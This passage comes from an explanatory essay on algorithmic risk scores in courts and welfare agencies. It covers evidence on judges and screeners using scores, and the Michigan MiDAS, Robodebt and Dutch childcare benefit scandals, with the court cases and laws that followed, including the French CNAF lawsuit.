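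*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants whose risk scores fell just either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion from jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

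The two economists then compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after 2002. The score had no net effect on how many nonviolent offenders went to prison, but it shifted prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones. They found no robust evidence that this shift reduced crime, as it should have if the scores gave judges useful information. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

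Age explains part of the failure. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The score raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15. Not every departure from the recommendations was a prediction error, because the judges were pursuing a goal the score leaves out. The comparisons in which algorithms beat judges may therefore exaggerate how badly judges predict. But the score was also a weak predictor. Even a better model that the economists built explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

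Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, yet sentences for rape fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright argues for Kentucky, but they can't rule out that the score changed judges' minds about how dangerous sex offenders were.

### The trial in Dane County

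Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to construct comparison groups. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran a randomised trial of the PSA from 2017 to 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge got the score and its recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports that the judge could "accept or modify or ignore" the recommendation.

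Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit. These percentages follow from their counts:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
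| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |
| Decisions against the recommendation | 30% | 24% |

The judge moved towards the recommendation in both directions, and the total number of people facing cash bail hardly changed.

Selective labels make it harder to tell whether the decisions got better, but randomisation makes the comparison possible. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each half. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave and 150 who don't. With the score, the judge releases 610 who behave and 130 who don't. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so releasing 10 more of them means that 10 fewer wrongly got cash bail. The score has prevented 10 wrong cash bails and 20 wrong releases, even though the total number of wrong cash bails remains unknown.

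When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real cases, they found that giving judges the score did not significantly improve their decisions. Following the PSA mechanically would have been worse than letting the judge decide, with or without the score, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. These results support keeping the judge but not adding the score. Because the data were incomplete, the team presents the results as an illustration of its method. The result may also depend on the trial's design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reallocated the Dane County cases among simulated judges and found that the way cases are assigned to judges can change the measured effect on decisions.

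### Where officials and scores did better

Richard Berk's 2017 evaluation of parole in Pennsylvania is the most favourable of the court and parole studies. The parole board began receiving machine-learning forecasts that sorted prisoners into three classes: likely to be arrested for a violent crime, for another crime, or not at all. Berk compared decisions made with and without a forecast, in circumstances close to random assignment. The overall release rate stayed the same, but the board released a different mix of people, and on balance the evidence suggested fewer arrests for both violent and nonviolent crime. Berk had developed the forecasts himself, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the result is plausible, because parole boards care a great deal about future violence and these forecasts separated it from other crime.

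In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score when deciding whether to send an investigator after someone phones to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Since 2016 a model has scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

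For a time, a software fault fed the model wrong inputs, so some of the scores that screeners saw were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores. They reported in 2020 that screeners' decisions had generally moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if that meant going to a supervisor. Screeners had no list of the wrong scores, but they could notice when a score didn't fit the phone call or the family's records.

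Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied race in the same system in 2022 and found that if the county had followed the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for information the model didn't have. This is good evidence that they changed the outcome, but weaker evidence that they improved it, because a smaller gap could also mean that they left some Black children in danger. Data on removals from home can't settle the question, because removal is itself a decision by the county.

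### Deference and selective departure

Officials may defer to a risk score they should have questioned, or depart from it for bad reasons. Psychologists call the first mistake automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice without checking it and stop looking for problems it hasn't reported. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated this in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students who relied on the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid.

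The court studies show more of the second failure, where the worry is that judges use the score when it suits them. Disagreeing with the score isn't in itself evidence of this, since the Dane County judge disagreed often and did better than the PSA. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they selectively invoked scores to justify punitive conditions before trial. *Judging Risk* also found that use varied widely and that the judges it surveyed had divided opinions.

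Unlike court data, experiments can hold the case constant. In 2019, Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case, varying the defendant's wealth and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to jail a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to jail a poor one. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in the same year that lay people who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and couldn't tell when the score was wrong. But their participants had only a short description to work from, while Allegheny's screeners had more information than the model.

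Explaining the score may not help much. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* tested explanations that showed eight sitting judges how a defendant's score would change if some fact about the defendant were different. The judges at first thought the changed facts were real. Once they understood that these facts were hypothetical, they ignored them because their job was to judge the actual defendant.

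### The argument over human review

Green used these findings to argue against policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. After examining 41 of them in 2022, he argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they shouldn't use at all, because they suggest that somebody will catch the errors. Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier warned that the human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. In Kentucky, blame moved the other way, from the judge to the legislature. If the judge can blame the recommendation and the tool's maker can blame the judge, both may have little reason to fix the mistake.

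Defenders of human review can reply that Allegheny's screeners caught errors, and that conditions there were better than Green's critique assumes. Reviewers need time, but Kentucky's judges set bail in a few minutes over the phone. Reviewers also need information that isn't already in the score, such as the Allegheny phone call. Without it, they have little basis for knowing which flags to overturn. They need real authority to disagree, but disagreeing shouldn't be so easy that nobody records a reason. Britain's benefits department prevents deference altogether by hiding the model's rating from the reviewer.

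Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. Judges see only their lenient mistakes, so experience alone will make them more cautious. Albright cites evidence that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for violence. An agency could correct for this by telling reviewers what happened after every lenient override, including the many cases where the person caused no trouble. It could also run trials to estimate how many harsh decisions were mistakes, since reviewers would still not see those.

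Green would keep people in these decisions, so the two sides are closer than they sound. He wants agencies to show that a tool is appropriate, and that the proposed review works, before they rely on either. That seems right, given how much the results differ between Allegheny and Kentucky, and it would rule out the systems that accused people with almost no review. But a law can require human review without requiring evidence that the reviewer helps.

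A county may test a risk score and still expand its use before the final results are in. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county memo (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's final results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

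## Automated accusations in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands

Defendants in Dane County at least appeared before a judge, who could ignore the score. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer program to issue findings of fraud against unemployed people, usually overnight, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits office also demanded repayment from people they suspected, without proving that they owed anything. Together, the three agencies wrongly pursued several hundred thousand people.

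| Step | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of suspicion | Employer's and claimant's records differ | Tax records and reported income differ | High risk score, or link to a suspected childcare agency |
| Presumption | No reply means fraud | Income was the same every fortnight | One unproven payment means no entitlement |
| What the person had to do | Answer within 10 or 14 days | Find old payslips | Document every childcare payment |
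| Recovery | Tax refunds, then wages | Tax refunds, debt collectors | Benefits stopped, full repayment |

Only the Dutch system included an actuarial score. The Michigan and Australian systems followed fixed rules written by staff and did not learn from past cases. They are relevant here because they involved a closely related mistake. An average may be a good reason to look at one person's file, but these systems treated an average, or a mismatch between two records, as an established fact about that person, and did not require anyone to look at the file.

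### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. Charette (2018) reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the system cost $44 million, replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, and was meant to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of the unemployment agency's staff.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS accused claimants of fraud. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The agency's "logic trees" classified claimants as fraudulent if they missed the deadline, or if they ticked certain answers, even if they also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor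 paid, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish their wages.

MiDAS had no way of determining intent. Neither does the French family benefits score, but a high score there only prompts a check.

Failure to reply was especially weak evidence of fraud because MiDAS searched years of old claims. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, and a year later it found her guilty because she hadn't answered. It billed her $34,475, of which $7,095 was benefits and the rest was a penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had little reason to read them.

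MiDAS could also create a mismatch by itself. It spread a person's earnings for a three-month quarter evenly over every week. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014, and the program assigned some of his earlier pay to the weeks when he was out of work. The state billed him for more than $12,000 and took $9,000 from his tax refunds. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) reprints a 2015 memo that includes his case.

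The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, covering 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. An earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases had produced the better-known error rate of 93 per cent. If those cases are among the 40,195, the error rate in the rest was about 75 per cent.

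These are false discovery rates for fraud, not for overpayment. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. In others, the wages the employer reported were earned in weeks when the person wasn't claiming. The 44 per cent rate is poor for human review, but staff used the same logic trees as the computer, so investigators who followed them also had to treat silence as fraud.

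Estimates of the number of people wrongly accused range from about 34,000 to 40,000. The lower figure seems to be the number of computer-only cases that the agency reversed. If the reversals were spread evenly over everyone in the review, the total would be about 35,000 people.

### Michigan's warnings and lawsuits

Lawyers for claimants were the first outsiders to notice the problem, because they saw a surge of appeals that the agency kept losing. Luke Shaefer, a professor of social work, then found 27,000 fraud cases for 2014 in public data, five times the usual number, according to FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015). A union and a legal charity sued in April 2015. In May, Shaefer and the lawyer Steve Gray sent their findings to the US Department of Labor.

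There were also warnings inside the project. The consultancy CSG advised that an examiner should review each decision the computer recommended, and that the questionnaire should tell people the consequences of not replying. The agency did neither. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded". A later opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* says it is unclear which director he told. The director from April 2014 said she knew of no problems until staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after they had run for 22 months.

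The agency also had a financial reason not to check its fraud accusations closely. A 2011 law let it keep part of what it collected, and its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). This doesn't prove that anyone kept a faulty system running for the money. But the rise in penalties looked like success, when it should have prompted someone to check a sample of cases.

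Switching off the automatic findings did not cancel the old debts. The state kept garnishing one woman's wages until July 2016. The union settled its case in early 2017. The state suspended collection and reviewed the old findings under the settlement, and the agency began refunding $20.8 million. A new state law required that a person verify any finding of fraud.

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman had received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time, but the state took his tax refund anyway the following June. In September it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. He and others sued for damages. An appeal court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that they had filed too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that people can claim money from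 the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process if no other adequate remedy exists.

The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a court gave final approval in January 2024. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people shared the money. They were fewer than one in ten of those wrongly accused, and they received an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The settlement excluded people whose money the state first took before a set date. In the separate Cahoo case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the agency's supervisors were not personally liable.

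### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, applied Michigan's averaging rule to whole years. It compared the annual income in a person's tax record with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two differed and the person sent no other evidence, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

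Take someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half. They earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Averaging gives A$1,000 in all 26. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. On an income of A$1,000 the person would be entitled to:

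550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100

They correctly received A$550, so the calculation produces an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year. They owe nothing.

Now take someone who earned the same A$26,000 during the 13 fortnights when they were claiming, and hid it:

| | Lost a job, then claimed | Claimed while hiding a job |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings while claiming | A$0 | A$26,000 |
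| Earnings in the rest of the year | A$26,000 | A$0 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$7,150 |
| Debt from averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

The method calculates the same incorrect debt for an honest claimant and a cheat, because the benefit depends on when somebody earned the money and an annual total doesn't show that.

Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. This is unlikely for people in irregular work, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The average was therefore least accurate for the people most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

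Previously, staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and asked employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, and since the scheme covered debts going back to 2010–11, some needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Over the life of the scheme, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

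### Why Robodebt lasted four years

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow the government to raise debts from averaged income alone. The proposal that went to cabinet left out that advice. Outside lawyers reached the same conclusion in 2018, but the department left their advice in draft and didn't act on it.

Recipients and journalists made the problem public at the end of 2016, and Whiteford wrote about averaging in 2017. That June, a Senate committee called for a halt, but the government refused. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also ruled against averaging many times. These rulings had little effect beyond the people who won their cases. The tribunal didn't publish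 them, they set no precedent, and the government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question.

When one woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it, which left the judge nothing to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the agency had taken, brought the next case. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid because averaged income wasn't enough to establish it. It said it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

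In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a Robodebt class action settlement worth about A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter", but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter': Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported his remark that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

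That was reasonable given the evidence the court had at the time. But a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 government documents, which revealed the legal warnings. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The lawyers for the class appealed against the original settlement in 2024 because of what the inquiry had found. Under a new settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026, the government will pay A$475 million in compensation on top of the original A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. The lawyers expect to start paying before the end of 2026, about eleven years after the first unlawful debts.

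### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare to about 583,000 households. Parents get the money in advance and must later be able to show what they spent. From 2013 the benefits office, part of the tax authority, used a risk classification model to score applications for the likelihood that they were inaccurate, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. (The model was separate from SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud.)

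A check could do damage because, until October 2019, the office and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs were entitled to no benefit at all. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents €2,000. If the parents can prove paying only €1,800 of that €2,000, a proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by a sixtieth and they would repay €167, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the full €10,000.

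Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped the benefits of thousands of families and demanded full repayment, sometimes because of a missing signature. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the office also denied some families debt restructuring, and that people had to sell their homes.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, first complained in 2014, when the benefits office cut off families who used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. The office treated the parents as suspects too. The national ombudsman took up their case in 2017 and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the office, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the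 Council of State accepted the office's reading of the law until 2019.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, and his party won the general election two months later.

### How much of the Dutch harm came from the model

The strongest case against the model concerns nationality. The Dutch data protection authority called the office's use of nationality data "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The office still held records of second nationality for 1.4 million people in May 2018, though it should have deleted them in 2014. The authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million in 2021, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate blacklist of suspected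 fraudsters that included some of the same parents.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) argues that the use of nationality shows that the model's designers or users assumed people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because selective labels can lead a model to give nationality weight without anyone holding that belief. But someone did include nationality as an input. Foreign parents need lawful residence to claim, but the office could have checked their residence status directly instead of using nationality.

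According to BTW Media, the Dutch parliamentary inquiry that reported in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state, concluding that they had become blind to people and the law. Politicians had demanded tougher enforcement, the law left officials little discretion, and the courts upheld the harsh results.

The dates support the inquiry. Families were losing their benefits for years before the model existed, and the office found the parents in the 2014 case through their childcare agency. The model also had no influence on how much a parent had to repay. In the example above, the legal rule accounts for all but €167 of the €10,000. The office would still have ruined families, though different ones, if it had applied the rule without the model. Abolishing only the rule would have left foreign parents facing discriminatory checks, but a small mistake would usually have led to a small bill.

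So the law and its enforcement probably explain most of the financial damage, while the model helps explain who suffered it. A more exact answer would require counting the families who first came to the office's attention through a high score. The office stopped using the model in July 2020.

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation, and the government had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. Recognised victims received at least €30,000, regardless of their losses, and €40,400 on average, according to the Dutch government (2026). About 60 per cent got the minimum, so the rest must have averaged about €56,000. The payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

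Parents with larger losses can claim more, but the process has been slow. By March 2026, only 1,069 had chosen the Dutch government's main route for such claims. The government blames its own repeated changes to the rules, which led some parents to wait in case they got a better offer. It has since promised not to change the rules again.

The Dutch press and parliament have also asked whether the state has paid some parents too much. It almost certainly has, because it set a flat minimum of €30,000. But paying only for proven losses would mean asking these parents for old receipts again.

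## What courts and legislation have achieved

Deanna Amato's lawsuit ended Robodebt four years after the scheme began, and more than six years later its victims were still waiting for most of their compensation. Four tests help in judging such a result: whether the harm stopped or shrank, whether that happened soon, whether the people harmed were compensated, and whether the next system was better. A case may pass only some of these tests, as *Test-Achats* did. It left existing insurance contracts unchanged and won no refunds, but insurers in the EU can no longer base the prices of new contracts on sex.

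| System | First used | What ended or changed it | Years | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | 2013 | Agency switched them off in 2015, four months after a lawsuit | 2 | $20 million |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | Government conceded a court case in 2019 | 4 | A$587 million in two settlements |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | Court judgment in 2020 | 6 | None |
| COMPAS at sentencing, Wisconsin | 2012 | Nothing; court required warnings in 2016 | – | None |
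| CNAF score, France | 2010 | No ruling yet; lawsuit since 2024 | 16 so far | None |

(The French start date comes from an amendment that MPs tabled in the Assemblée nationale.)

MiDAS and Robodebt probably ended soonest because they sent people bills. Someone with a bill knows about the harm, can show it to a judge and has money to win back, whereas people rarely get a letter about a risk score.

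### Wisconsin's warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a secret formula, that the score described a group instead of him, and that the formula took sex into account.

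The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that including sex made it more accurate. But judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they have to give other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a score must also warn them that:

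- the formula is secret
- the score rests on group data
- nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minorities
- its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing

The court upheld Loomis's sentence and Wisconsin continued to use COMPAS, so the case fails the first test. The limits on judges are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and an appeal court cannot check that. The warnings are little help to judges because they list doubts about the score but not the size of its errors or the direction in which to correct them. It is unclear whether the warnings have changed any sentences.

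### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, let Dutch agencies combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debt and benefits records. A risk model then picked out residents of chosen neighbourhoods for investigation. A coalition of civil society groups and a trade union sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour in February 2020.

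The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to interfere with private life only if it strikes a fair balance between its aim and the intrusion. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. The state refused to reveal SyRI's risk model or indicators because, it said, people could then adapt their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. This was a serious concern because agencies had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods. The agencies also had no duty to tell people that the model had flagged them. The court concluded that the law was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, and it left open whether a flag was an automated decision under data protection law.

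COMPAS's method was secret too, but the Wisconsin court made the defendant, Loomis, bear the consequences, while the Dutch court made the state bear them. The difference is partly justified, because Loomis at least knew his score and could correct his answers.

The judgment ended SyRI, and the government did not appeal. Its direct effect was small because agencies had used SyRI in only a handful of projects, and Rotterdam had already pulled out of its project in 2019. Nobody got compensation, because the case was about the law and not any person's losses. The judgment did not stop the use of other systems. The childcare benefits office used its risk model for another five months, and Rotterdam used its welfare model until 2021. Lighthouse Reports later found that Dutch authorities had kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. A broader law on data sharing between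 authorities, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", took effect in 2025.

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a more open successor, but the city had begun designing it before the judgment, so the court deserves little credit for it.

### When a score counts as a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, consent and laws with suitable safeguards. Organisations often argued that it didn't apply to their scores because a person made the final decision.

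After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask about the score, because the lender doesn't know how it was calculated and the bureau claims to have decided nothing.

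The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision. If a lender refuses 95 of every 100 applicants below a cutoff, the score clearly determines the outcome, but lawyers can argue either way if it refuses 60. De Cooman, a legal scholar, lists several disputes of this kind about Article 22, including what counts as a decision when profiling has several stages.

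The court's next important ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when an automated credit check led an operator to refuse a customer a €10-a-month phone contract. The customer asked why. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them the formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. A company might instead tell them how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

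Judges in an American study ignored hypothetical explanations of this kind, but such explanations are more useful to rejected customers because they show what to correct or change. However, no individual explanation can reveal discrimination. A woman may learn that a recent change of address lowered her score without learning that the same rule lowers women's scores more often than men's. Someone has to count the results by group to find that out.

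Both rulings interpreted the law and awarded no money. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score with twelve published criteria, though no court ordered it to. But breaking the rules on automated decisions can now be expensive. *Décisions automatisées*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, reports a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber.

### The lawsuit against the French benefits score

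In 2024, fifteen organisations asked CNAF, the French family benefits agency, to stop scoring households. It didn't reply, which French law treats as a refusal. Their lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, then challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2024). Ten more organisations, including trade unions and European rights groups, have since joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group leading it.

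They argue that scoring more than 13 million households a month is disproportionate to the aim of finding overpayments, that each score is an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, and that the system indirectly discriminates against single mothers, foreigners and poor people. They allege direct discrimination as a fallback if those claims fail.

#### Is the score an automated decision?

CNAF argued in court that its staff must be using their own judgment, because 37 per cent of households with scores of 0.9 or more had no check in the following twelve months. *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, used the same data to show that the share checked rises with the score, from 28 per cent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 per cent for scores above 0.9. The figures also combine all the local offices, although each has its own threshold for a check.

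Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics working group, gives the claimants better evidence. Inspectors see the files in order of score and check almost all of the top 1 per cent. A rate of 63 per cent is well below SCHUFA's "almost every time", but the rate for the top 1 per cent is not. The result may therefore depend on which households the court considers. The working group saw a real risk that a court would treat the score as an automated decision.

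The effect on the person must also be significant. CNAF says that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, told the court that checks cause anxiety, intrude on private life and can make people feel under suspicion. The claimants also argue that if the score hardly affected who gets checked, CNAF would have no good reason to process everyone's data, and that argument is hard to answer.

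#### The internal study

In October 2025, CNAF's statisticians gave its ethics committee a study of the households that the score selects. Some of the claimants sit on that committee, and they put the study before the court. These figures are for the version then in use:

| Household | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
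| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receiving RSA, the minimum income benefit | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Couple, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

Based on the working group's figure of 160,000 such checks in 2024, roughly 3.6 per cent of single parents had one, against 0.7 per cent of other households, so single parents were about five times as likely to be checked. They were only about twice as likely to have large, long overpayments. The working group puts that rate at 31 per cent for single parents and 18 per cent for all households, which implies about 15.5 per cent for everyone else.

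Single parents are overrepresented among those checked because CNAF checks only the very top of the ranking, where riskier groups are most concentrated. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of those checked if CNAF checked the top 1 per cent of households, and 40 to 43 per cent if it checked the top 5 per cent. They would make up 16 per cent if it checked everybody.

CNAF can reply that it applies the same ranking to everyone, as defenders of a single cutoff recommend. It also told the court that random selection would put pressure on other people, which is true. With 160,000 random checks, it would check about 26,000 single parents instead of about 78,000, and 134,000 other households instead of 82,000.

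But under French law, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage must be a necessary and appropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. The ombudsman concluded in October 2025 that CNAF had not shown that its practice met this test. CNAF could show this by publishing how often checks find a large overpayment in each group, especially among households just above the cutoff. Instead, it questioned the reliability of its own statisticians' study, although the study had covered every household on its books in 2024.

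The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. Normally, once claimants present facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to justify itself. CNAF argues that this rule doesn't apply because the claimants represent no identified victim. The claimants cite *Feryn*, a 2008 case in which the EU Court of Justice applied the rule to a claim by a Belgian equality body with no identified victim. The claimants' argument seems stronger, since only CNAF has the data and its own working group assumed that CNAF would have to prove its case.

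#### The source code

CNAF had refused for years to release the code of the version in use. On 15 January 2026 it published the code and weights of a version it had just introduced. Five days later it filed a brief that still defended secrecy and didn't mention the release, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*.

Within about two weeks, the claimants had used the published weights to extend their claim of direct discrimination. Under those weights, having a child over 19 multiplies a household's odds of a large overpayment by 1.5 or 2.1, depending on the month, and receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits multiplies them by up to 2.9. CNAF answers that it already needs such facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that choosing whom to inspect disadvantages people, while calculating a benefit does not.

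Direct discrimination is nonetheless probably the claimants' weakest claim. French law protects people from discrimination based on economic vulnerability, but if using any input that reflects income or benefits counted as such discrimination, hardly any useful inputs would remain. The working group says the only alternative would be random selection. Some of the claimants might welcome that, but a court may hesitate to ban targeting altogether.

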